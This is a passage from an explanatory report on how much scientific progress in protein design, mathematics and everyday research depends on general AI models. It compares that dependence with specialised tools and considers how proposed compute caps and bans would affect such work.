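If Claude found the repeats independently, it took a day to find something that specialists had noticed and considered worth years of study. That would be a good sign of general models' ability to search, although the Copenhagen team spent much of those years trying to understand the enzymes, which Claude has not done. If Mestre's information or the scientists' guidance helped, the search is much weaker evidence of that ability. Either way, finding the enzymes did not require a general model, because people had come across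 them in 2022, before Anthropic released its first Claude model.

### Protein design with Claude in charge

A month before the enzyme announcement, Anthropic published a stronger laboratory result. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, Claude chose where the proteins should bind to each target and ran public design programs, including RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, rather than relying only on its own reasoning about amino acids. It then selected designs for two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, to make and test.

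The companies confirmed 354 binders among 1,320 designs, and Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. For one target, RBX1, 40% of its designs worked in the most successful setup, compared with 3.7% of entries in an earlier competition. It failed on maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface gives a binder little to hold on to.

| Setup | Share of designs that bound |
| --- | --- |
| Typical design campaign | 10–15% |
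| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target per session | 35.1% |

Anthropic's scientists gave no guidance after their first prompt, but that prompt supplied some human expertise. It was about 16,000 words long and covered protein design in detail.

Only the two middle rows compare two general models with the same tools. Mythos Preview is the stronger model, but its lead of four percentage points could be due to chance, with roughly 400 designs from each model. Opus 4.8 also designed working binders for TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira, while Mythos Preview failed to. Giving each target its own session seemed to help more than using the stronger model, although those sessions also had more than twice as much computing time per target.

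The typical rate in the first row comes from other people's projects, with other targets and often less computing. It doesn't show what an expert or a fixed script would have achieved with the same programs and 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The closest evidence is Biohub's work with ESMFold2, where 36% to 88% of the minibinders bound with no general model in charge. Two of Biohub's five targets, EGFR and PD-L1, were also on Claude's list. Biohub's results show that a high success rate does not require a general model, but they don't prove that the specialised program is better, because Claude's list was longer and included proteins that designers find especially hard.

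Claude mostly replaced labour. A specialist often needs days or weeks to run these programs for one target, and Claude ran them for more than a dozen targets in 48 hours. Adaptyv Bio describes the same division of work, in which general models plan, specialised models design, and automated laboratories measure.

General models can also suggest the next experiment, at least in routine work. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw data from a chemical analysis. The model flagged some of the signals as possibly coming from hydrogen atoms attached to nitrogen or oxygen, and proposed adding heavy water to check. The laboratory had independently run the same test three days after the first measurement. A trained chemist would consider this test standard, and nobody yet has comparable evidence for choices that experts find difficult.

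### What the specialised tools contribute

Researchers have more often tested such systems without their tools than without their general model. Biomni, an agent for biology research, combines a general model with many databases and programs. *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports that Biomni diagnosed patients from their genomes with about 85% accuracy, compared with 5% for Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 general model, on its own. On a set of difficult exam questions, the gap was smaller, with Biomni scoring 17.3% and Claude 6%, and letting Claude do research halved it.

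Laura Luebbert and her colleagues found something similar when they gave several agents a simpler task, retrieving virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models made too many mistakes to build a reliable dataset, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the researchers added a conventional program that always returns the same result for the same request.

These experiments show that general models need specialised tools in biology, but not that the tools need a general model. To test that, researchers would have to give the same tools, budget and laboratory to human experts, to a fixed script and to agents running on models of different strengths. The Virtual Lab included no such comparison, and the enzyme search could hardly have included one, because nobody can repeat a discovery under fair conditions once it is known.

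### What each halt would stop

If developers stopped building larger general models, every system in this section would still run. Gottweis and colleagues designed the co-scientist to work with any model, and expect it to improve with stronger ones. It can also run for longer on the same model. Researchers could apply existing agents to far more targets, and many laboratories have barely started using them.

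Doing without a much better model would mean losing whatever it could add to the choice of hypotheses, and the laboratory evidence so far doesn't show how much that is. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview differed only slightly in binder design, but specialised programs do much of the difficult work there. Judging which disease mechanism deserves five years of research relies far more on broad knowledge, so a stronger model might help much more. Amodei's argument depends on this kind of judgement, which nobody has tested properly. Even if he is right, the experiments would remain slow. Claude's designs took two days, but making and testing them took weeks.

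A cap on all large training runs would add little to these losses. Many of the agents' gains come from computing done after training, which would not count toward the cap. Models the size of C2S-Scale, such as MedGemma, need far less training compute than Aguirre's limit allows.

If governments withdrew existing general models, the Virtual Lab, the co-scientist and Claude's design sessions would stop. ESM, AlphaFold-Multimer, RFdiffusion and Rosetta would keep working, but specialists would have to run them by hand again. Small laboratories would lose the most because, unlike large drug companies, they often don't have such specialists. Some already face a milder version of this problem because, as of August 2026, Anthropic blocked protein design in Claude Fable 5 for general users. It did so because the same skills could help someone make a biological weapon.

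C2S-Scale and GPT-4b micro would be difficult cases for a regulator because they do specialised work but began as general language models. A law that covered adapted copies of such models would probably cover them. Developers could try to rebuild them from biological data alone, which would show how much the general pretraining had contributed. Retro would still have its redesigned proteins, since a laboratory can make them from their sequences without the model.

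## Mathematics and theoretical physics

AI can test ideas far faster in mathematics than in biology, because a mathematical argument needs no laboratory and a computer can check it line by line. Specialised systems led the field in 2024, but general language models overtook them in 2025. In 2026 the general models began to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

### From AlphaProof to full marks

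The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school pupils six hard problems, each worth seven points, over two days. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of that year's problems. They scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A network proposed the next step and estimated which lines of argument were promising, a search explored them, and Lean rejected any step that didn't follow. The network then trained on the proofs it had found and tried harder problems. DeepMind had used the same approach for chess and Go. To create enough practice material, DeepMind used Gemini, a general-purpose model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.

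AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model trained on artificial geometry problems with a program that applies the rules of geometry. When the program could make no further deductions, the model generated a point or a line to add to the figure. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side, because the triangle then splits into two matching halves.

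Both systems needed people to translate the contest problems into formal language. AlphaProof also took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get four and a half hours to solve three.

A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, without needing a formal language, and kept to the time limit. Each solved five of the six problems and reached gold level. DeepMind had given its model a collection of worked solutions and some general hints. In July 2026 two Chinese systems got perfect scores, according to an AFP report in ABC Color, *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026).

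| Year | System | Type | Points out of 42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised | 28 |
| 2025 | Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI | General language models | 35 each |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 from RedNote (Xiaohongshu) | Language model | 42 |
| 2026 | Huawei's Xiaoyi agent | Agent tuned for competitions | 42 |

The 2025 and RedNote scores come from Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. In *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT168, Zhong (2026) describes Huawei's entry as a contest-optimised agent that could use algebra and geometry software. Zhong presents it as an example of a wider trend towards building specialised agents on general models.

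### How AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that even an Olympiad gold medal did not show that AI could do research, because Olympiad problems have known answers. Research results came the following year, in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20.

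One result from October is easier to explain. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle about variables that are each either true or false. The puzzle is a list of conditions with three parts each, such as

(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₃ or x₄),

and the task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies all of them. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so trying them all soon becomes hopeless. Researchers had found faster methods, but the exponent still grew in proportion to n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method could avoid this. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis says that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

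OpenAI's algorithm needs only about

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. The O stands for a constant factor. If we divide the exponent by n, we get roughly log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Whatever value of c someone picks, the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps, so the hypothesis is false.

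The ratio falls very slowly as the number of variables grows. With base-2 logarithms and the constant ignored, it is 1 for 2¹⁶ variables, 1/2 for 2²⁵⁶ and 1/16 for 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm simply tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every puzzle that could fit in a computer.

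Theorists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Now that it has been refuted, those arguments no longer support their conclusions, which may still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover weaker versions of such results from a 1990 conjecture that the new algorithm doesn't contradict.

Two companies independently found a subexponential-time algorithm for 3-SAT. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens, or about a hundred books' worth of text. Human researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the announcements.

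### How much AI has solved

djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than between 1992 and 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. Mentions measure attention rather than importance, but it is hard to think of a fair ranking on which 2026 would look ordinary.

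Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching until one turns up, were a minority of AI's results in two sets of problems. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share, 21%, among the 372 problems in OpenAI's largest release, on October 6.

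OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. That is a large number of results, but nobody could choose which problems they would come from. This limitation matters less in mathematics, where progress on any of the problems is welcome, than in medicine, where a patient needs the answer to a particular one.

### Theoretical physics

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished calculations from their own fields, with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One problem was to redo a known calculation about black holes in four dimensions instead of five. The researchers gave 50 problems to general AI agents, without hints.

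| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 21 | 26 |

Astra cost about $2.30 per problem. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found mistakes in the experts' solutions. Each agent attempted the set only once, so small differences in score may be due to chance, but the gap between Astra and the open-weight models is large.

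Even so, AI agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues explain that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in physics research. Someone first has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation. In their experience, agents asked for new problems tend to propose ones that people find dull, and agents that get stuck are bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem.

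### Why general models won

Checkable answers help explain why AI became good at mathematics. A developer can let a model attempt a problem thousands of times and train it to produce more attempts like the ones that succeed. This takes little human work when a computer can check the answers. But AlphaProof, a specialised system, also learned by trial and error, so checkable answers are a weaker explanation for why general models overtook specialised ones.

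The advantage of general models probably came from their broader training. They can learn from problems in ordinary language, which are far more plentiful than formal ones, and their training data includes much of the literature. Astra solved 46 of the physics problems without web search, although many relied on formulas from published papers. It had apparently memorised those formulas.

Ideas also carry over between areas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. OpenAI's model used this trick and two papers that built on it to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". A system trained on only one branch of mathematics would have been much less likely to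 make that connection.

None of this proves that a model needs to know about cooking or contract law to do mathematics. Testing that would require training a model of the same size on mathematics, science and code alone, and nobody has published such a test at the frontier. General models have also received far more money and computing than AlphaProof did. But OpenAI did not build a separate mathematics system for its first batch of ten results that summer. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying the results came from an early version of its next major model, for about $2,000 worth of tokens.

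Mathematics also suits language models because people write it down. Protein shapes were known only from experiments, so AlphaFold had to learn from an archive of their results. This may be why general models have overtaken AlphaProof but still trail specialised systems at predicting protein structures.

### What proof checkers still do

Lean is a proof checker that contains no AI and runs on an ordinary computer. It accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which makes it valuable when a model produces hundreds of long proofs at once and few people are qualified to read them. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the problems in the October release came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the release's proofs and repaired 14 others, about what one would expect from difficult new mathematics.

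Writing a proof for Lean, a specialised proof checker, can be laborious because it requires details that people skip. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of a proof that relies on a computer being able to combine some strings of bits quickly. He did not mention this when he explained the proof in January 2025 because it is so obvious, but proving it formally is very complicated. General models now do much of this work, which has made Lean more useful.

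Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what people intended. A person has to compare the two, as Szeider did for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He found that OpenAI's formal statement was correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the paper's.

### Solving and understanding

In the September 2026 declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies use famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want, and that the companies' race was harming the field.

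In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult new proof. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and he had none. A mathematician learns even less from Lean than Fortnow did from checking the steps himself, because Lean confirms only that they are valid.

But understanding can come later. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week of OpenAI disproving the 1946 conjecture, people had used the technique on another one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he was sure that some of the new ideas would prove useful if mathematicians absorbed them. He sees this as a reason to keep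 human understanding at the centre of the work.

The medallists' objection is weaker in medicine, because doctors can use a drug that nobody fully understands if trials show that it works.

### Whether this carries over to medicine

Those trials are also the main reason to doubt that medicine will follow mathematics. Claude's protein designs took weeks to make and test, and the MASAI trial took nearly five years to evaluate one program. Nobody can train a model on millions of attempts when each takes that long. A proof checker is reliable because mathematicians made the rules it applies. An accurate computer model of a cell or a patient could replace the experiment, but biologists are still discovering the rules it would need.

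Calculations in physics are as easy to check as those in mathematics, but AI has achieved less in physics because so much of the work is deciding what to calculate. Medicine has the same difficulty, and its experiments are slow. The mathematical results are therefore good evidence that general models will take over the checkable parts of medical research, such as statistics, simulation and the kind of software that ERA writes, but weak evidence that the same models will find cures. Training on mathematics may make a model better at reasoning about disease, but a higher score on physics calculations doesn't show that it does.

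### Mathematics under the three halts

If work on larger general models halted, mathematicians would still have the systems that produced these results, provided the companies kept running them. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result in the October release cost between $100 and $1,000 to find, so mathematicians could try many more problems, or try the same ones for longer. Some problems would presumably need a stronger model. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, is still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. He admits, though, that he did not foresee models finding proofs for themselves.

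A cap on all large training runs could matter more here than in medicine. Trial-and-error learning, which made the models good at mathematics, is a form of training, so developers could do less of it if regulators counted it towards the cap. A model trained only on mathematics would have to stay under the same limit.

Withdrawing existing general models would end most of this work. Proofs already written would remain valid and Lean could still check new ones, but people would have to write them. AlphaProof might remain usable, since its developers used Gemini only to prepare the training problems, but that would leave mathematicians with a system that fell a point short of gold at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers could try to build a stronger system from mathematical text alone. It would have to read ordinary language to use the literature, and a regulator would have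 to decide whether a model that can read and reason about any mathematical paper is still narrow.

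## Which models published research uses

The seven cases above are prominent, and research that relies on more ordinary AI rarely makes the news. Regulators list the 1,614 AI devices that companies may sell to American hospitals, but nobody keeps such a list for research. The largest attempt to document which AI models researchers use is *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), from the FutureTech group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The study traced how half a million papers used foundation models released up to 2024.

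### Separating use from mention

The team started from a list of 2,100 AI systems compiled by Epoch AI and kept the 1,629 it considered foundation models. Its definition is broad enough to include GPT-4, AlphaFold 2 and AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The team then found 522,248 papers that cite at least one of these models and extracted about 1.4 million citations, each with three sentences of context.

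Many papers mention AI only as background, so a citation does not show that anyone ran the model. The team had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, sort the citations by whether the paper only mentions the cited model, uses it unchanged, or customises it by training it further. The study counts use and customisation as adoption.

In 2024, about 1.5% of all publications adopted a foundation model, and about 2.5% mentioned one without adopting it. Counting every citing paper as an adopter would give 4%, more than two and a half times the real share. Over the latest five years, this method would overestimate adoption by 160%.

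The classifier also made mistakes. It labelled up to 4.6% of background mentions as adoption, and one such mistake is enough to turn a paper into an apparent adopter. If a paper mentions models n times without using any, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of counting it wrongly is

1 − (1 − 0.046)ⁿ,

which is 38% for ten mentions. To correct for this, the researchers checked by hand a sample of papers in which the classifier had labelled exactly one sentence as adoption. They then applied Bayes' theorem to papers with the same number of citations:

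P(false adopter) = P(false adopter | one label) × P(one label) / P(one label | false adopter).

The first term on the right comes from the hand check, the second from the full dataset and the third from the classifier's error rate. Without the correction, the estimates would have been 22% too high for adoption and 124% too high for customisation.

### Small, open and several years old

Adoption grew from 0.06% of publications in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024. It was far higher in linguistics and computer science (19%) than in medicine or the natural sciences. For comparison, Trişović and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of biomedical studies use microscopy.

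Vision models, which analyse images, made up 62% of all use and language models 25%. By 2024, vision models made up nearly half and language models 29%. Models built for biology, especially AlphaFold 2, dominated in biology and chemistry. The table's adoption column covers 2024, and its other columns cover papers from 2019 to 2024.

| Field | Papers adopting a model | Most-adopted model (share of adoptions) | Average parameters | Average age of model |
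| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 1.7% | AlphaFold 2 (41%) | 101 million | 4.0 years |
| Chemistry | 0.9% | AlphaFold 2 (56%) | 117 million | 3.3 years |
| Medicine | 1.0% | ResNet-152 (14%) | 73 million | 5.4 years |
| Physics | 0.5% | ResNet-152 (16%) | 69 million | 6.0 years |
| Linguistics | 38% | BERT-Large (26%) | 635 million | 3.3 years |

ResNet-152 is an image network that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2015 and trained on everyday photographs. A network trained this way can already recognise edges and textures, so it needs fewer scans to learn a medical task. This probably explains why 45% of the medical papers that adopted a model customised it. Only 13% did so in chemistry, where AlphaFold 2 works well without customisation.

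Nearly three quarters of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, and about two fifths had fewer than 100 million. By then the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model adopted in science, whereas in 2015 the average adopted model was 5.4 times as large as the average new one. Across all of science, researchers had adopted models with more than 100 billion parameters fewer than 10,000 times. Since 2019, 78% of the adopted models have been open-weight.

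### Whether scientists needed larger models

These findings support the campaigners' claim. Most of the models that scientists adopted in 2024 were smaller than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers could have done nearly all of this work even if nobody had trained a model on the scale of GPT-4. Most of the models are also open, so laboratories can keep their own copies.

However, the study counts papers without weighting them by value, so a paper that uses ResNet to sort photographs of leaves counts as much as one that uses a frontier model to find a drug. These figures would not show whether a few uses of the largest models were worth far more than the rest.

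Trišović and colleagues instead interpret their results as a sign that scientists are missing out by using too few models, and ones that are too old and too small. Since 2020, a tenfold increase in a model's parameters has been associated with 1.2 times as many citations for the paper using it, and with publication in a journal whose impact factor is 0.9 higher (impact factor is roughly the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive in a year). Both relationships hold after the researchers control for field and year of publication.

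That doesn't show that larger models produce better science. Well-funded laboratories can more easily afford to run them, but also have better equipment and more staff, and the study doesn't control for these advantages. Papers that use a fashionable model may also attract citations for that reason alone. Size is a poor basis for comparing different kinds of model, because a structural biologist can't improve a prediction by replacing AlphaFold 2 with a much larger language model. The two regressions explain only about 9% of the variation in impact factor and 14% of the variation in citations, so a model's size doesn't help much in predicting how an individual paper will do.

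The researchers call this evidence suggestive. Microsoft was among the study's funders, and OpenAI provided research credits. A better test is to give models of different strengths the same scientific problem, as ERA's developers did. A stronger model helped them a great deal with flu forecasts but hardly at all with cell data.

The age of the models is also hard to interpret. Some of the lag is the time it takes to do a study and publish it. Old open models also have the advantage of staying the same, so other researchers can repeat the work. But a typical lag of three to six years is long enough to suggest that many scientists could have used a better model.

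### What the citations miss

The data end in 2024, and many papers from that year report work that began before GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Scientists were already changing which models they used. Between 2020 and 2023, use of closed models grew 423% a year from a very low level, while use of open models grew 24% a year. The average size of an adopted model quadrupled between 2022 and 2024. In a small sample of economics papers published since 2023, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a general-purpose model, was as popular as BERT.

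Scientists seldom cite a chatbot that summarised their reading, debugged a script or improved their English. Most journals require authors to declare AI help with writing, but few do, according to Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen quoted in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026).

Trišović and colleagues reply that a paper should include everything needed to interpret and replicate its results, so uncited uses are probably less important. This is reasonable when a model only polished sentences, but less so when it wrote code that the scientist could not have written alone.

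### How many scientists use AI

Surveys can measure this everyday use. In a survey with more than 6,200 respondents, about 80% of researchers at Germany's Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies said they use AI in their work (Digital Watch's *Most German researchers now use AI*). In 2023, only 17% used generative AI every week. The most common uses include testing ideas, writing code and drafting papers (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2025). In a Russian survey of about 1,200 scientists, 85% used AI and 35% used it daily (Российская газета's *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе*, 2026).

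Google surveyed 637 scientists for a September 2026 report. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46.6% used AI intensively and 7.2% rarely or never. Google recruited them through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. In the *Nature* poll mentioned earlier, 34% said they never used AI, so the true level of use is uncertain. Surveys also can't show how much scientists depend on AI, because one who translates a single abstract and one who has an agent run every analysis may both say they use it.

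### Traces of AI in biomedical papers

Text studies don't depend on who answers a survey, because they look for signs of AI writing in the papers themselves. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) examined 1.2 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025 for 379 words that became much more common after ChatGPT appeared, such as "delves", "potential" and "these".

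Let q be the share of papers that contain a given word, h the share that would contain it if people wrote without AI, and a the share among papers written with AI. If a fraction β of papers had AI help, then

q = (1 − β)h + βa, so β = (q − h) / (a − h).

Nobody can directly observe a, the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain a given word, but it can't be more than 1. The share of all abstracts written with AI help, β, is therefore at least (q − h) / (1 − h). In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these" (q), compared with the 33% predicted by the trend from 2018 to 2022 (h), so at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, of abstracts had AI help. To get closer to the true figure, the researchers searched for many words at once. Nearly every abstract written with AI should contain at least one of those words, so the value of a should be close to 1.

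By this method, the share of papers with signs of AI-assisted writing rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 89% in December 2025. Other methods give much lower figures. Gray's *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) lists estimates of 7% to 16% for papers published in 2024. Holzwarth and colleagues say some earlier methods could only estimate the minimum share.

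The researchers' figure may be too high, because scientists who read a lot of AI-written text may have started to use its marker words in their own writing. If 95% of papers contain a marker word and the trend predicts 84%, the formula gives 69%. If 89% would have contained one even without AI, the answer would be 55%. The researchers tested their method on simulated papers and recovered the true rate to within two percentage points, but they assumed in the simulation that people's own vocabulary stays the same.

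AI has changed how most biomedical papers are written, but only about 1% of medical papers in 2024 adopted a foundation model in a way that citations reveal. Both can be true because a chatbot can edit a paper without producing any of its results. Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length and found signs of AI in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. In 2025, the share of papers affected was 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere, so help with English is probably an important reason for using AI.

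### What scientists ask chatbots to do

AI companies can see what people type, which surveys and text studies don't capture. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports almost 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, from about 1.3 million users. The number of messages grew by 47% during 2025. OpenAI counted messages as advanced if they were research-oriented and required graduate-level knowledge to answer, so the users include students and engineers as well as working scientists.

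OpenAI later studied 1,819 academic scientists who had enrolled in a special ChatGPT plan. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages. They also found that more than two thirds had used ChatGPT to generate or refine ideas. The scientists had chosen to join, and software classified their messages without anyone reading them, which protects privacy but makes misclassifications hard to find.

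Anthropic found a different pattern in *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), which analysed about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions on Claude and 48.1% on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Generating ideas and hypotheses accounted for only 4.2% and 2.1%, although the 528 scientists in an accompanying survey ranked it as most important to research results. The companies have different customers and categorise their data differently, so neither set of figures represents science as a whole.

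Anthropic also found that scientists use Claude most for tasks it does well. Tasks in the top fifth of its capability ratings came up on Claude about twice as often as expected from the time researchers spend on them, and four times as often on Claude Code. Scientists might therefore use stronger models for more of their work. But gathering data takes up an estimated 28.6% of researchers' time, and much of that work is physical.

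Google's report, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), is the most relevant to the campaigners' claim because it covers both general-purpose and specialised models. It combines a survey of scientists with data from 15 million Gemini interactions and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models. Scientists used general models for coding, writing and general analysis, and specialised ones for predictions and simulations in their own fields, with little overlap. Those surveyed used specialised models about as much as they used coding assistants.

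Codreanu and colleagues, who include two researchers from the MIT study, conclude that the two kinds of AI complement each other. If so, keeping only the specialised models would preserve less of the benefit than the MIT figures suggest. But a division of labour doesn't show how much worse either kind would work without the other. The companies' data also don't show whether a smaller or older general model would have done the job.

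### Ordinary research under the three halts

All of this research would still be possible under a halt on larger general models. AI was already used in about half of biomedical papers in 2024, when the best models were far weaker than today's, so help with writing doesn't depend on further scaling. Scientists would lose any help that better models could give with analysis and choosing ideas. Some of that benefit would be delayed anyway by the need for experiments, since 41% of the scientists in Google's survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

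Networks the size of ResNet or AlphaFold 2 make up most of what the MIT study counted, and a cap on all large training runs would not affect them.

If governments withdrew existing general models, those networks could stay in use, as long as the law did not treat every foundation model as general-purpose. Most scientists would still notice the change in their daily work. Open-weight language models could do much of the editing if they remained legal. If not, researchers who write in a second language would lose the most. In 2025, about 85% of biomedical papers from South Korea showed signs of AI-assisted writing, compared with 28% from the United Kingdom.

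## What bans and treaty drafts would leave in use

The three halts are simplified versions of what campaigners and legislators have drafted. The actual drafts combine them, and whether a genome model or a clinical assistant stays legal can depend on a threshold or a single verb. This section compares a draft treaty, an American bill, a British bill and Aguirre's plan, none of which is in force.

### A treaty that caps training

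The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has long argued that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institute's plan for preventing that. Under this plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing towards superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely, which might take decades.

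The plan's limits on training compute are in *Article IV* of a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training, in which developers refine a model they have already trained, above 10²³ FLOP. Anyone planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it to a new international agency, hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run could start if the agency did not respond within 30 days, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked, subject to appeal. It could also monitor the run and order a pause. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

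The table shows how the main limits would apply to models from earlier sections if developers were about to train them for the first time. The figure for gpt-oss-120b comes from Scher and colleagues.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Status under the treaty draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 2 (one run) | 3 × 10²¹ | Free of oversight |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 9 × 10²² | Monitored |
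| Largest ESMC model | 2.2 × 10²³ | Monitored |
| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Banned |

AlphaFold 2 would not even be monitored unless the agency added its six training runs together. The largest Evo 2 model processes only DNA, but its training used more than twice the compute the cap allows. Because the limits apply to all AI training, a rule meant to stop superintelligence would also restrict biology models of this size.

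The cap might do little immediate harm to biology. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, a developer could train a model of about 18 billion parameters under the cap, using all the DNA Evo 2 was trained on. Evo 2's developers say their 20-billion-parameter version performs as well as the 40-billion one. The cap would do more harm later if biologists collected much more data and needed larger models to learn from it.

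Monitoring could also burden medicine. A foundation model for CT scans might well need more than 10²² FLOP, and its developer would then have to let foreign inspectors see patients' scans. The draft requires access logs and protection against copying, but hospitals might still refuse to share their data.

Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They admit that the agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", but they expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at the cap more capable by the time an agreement takes effect, so the loss would be smaller than the table suggests.

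### The treaty's exception for medicine

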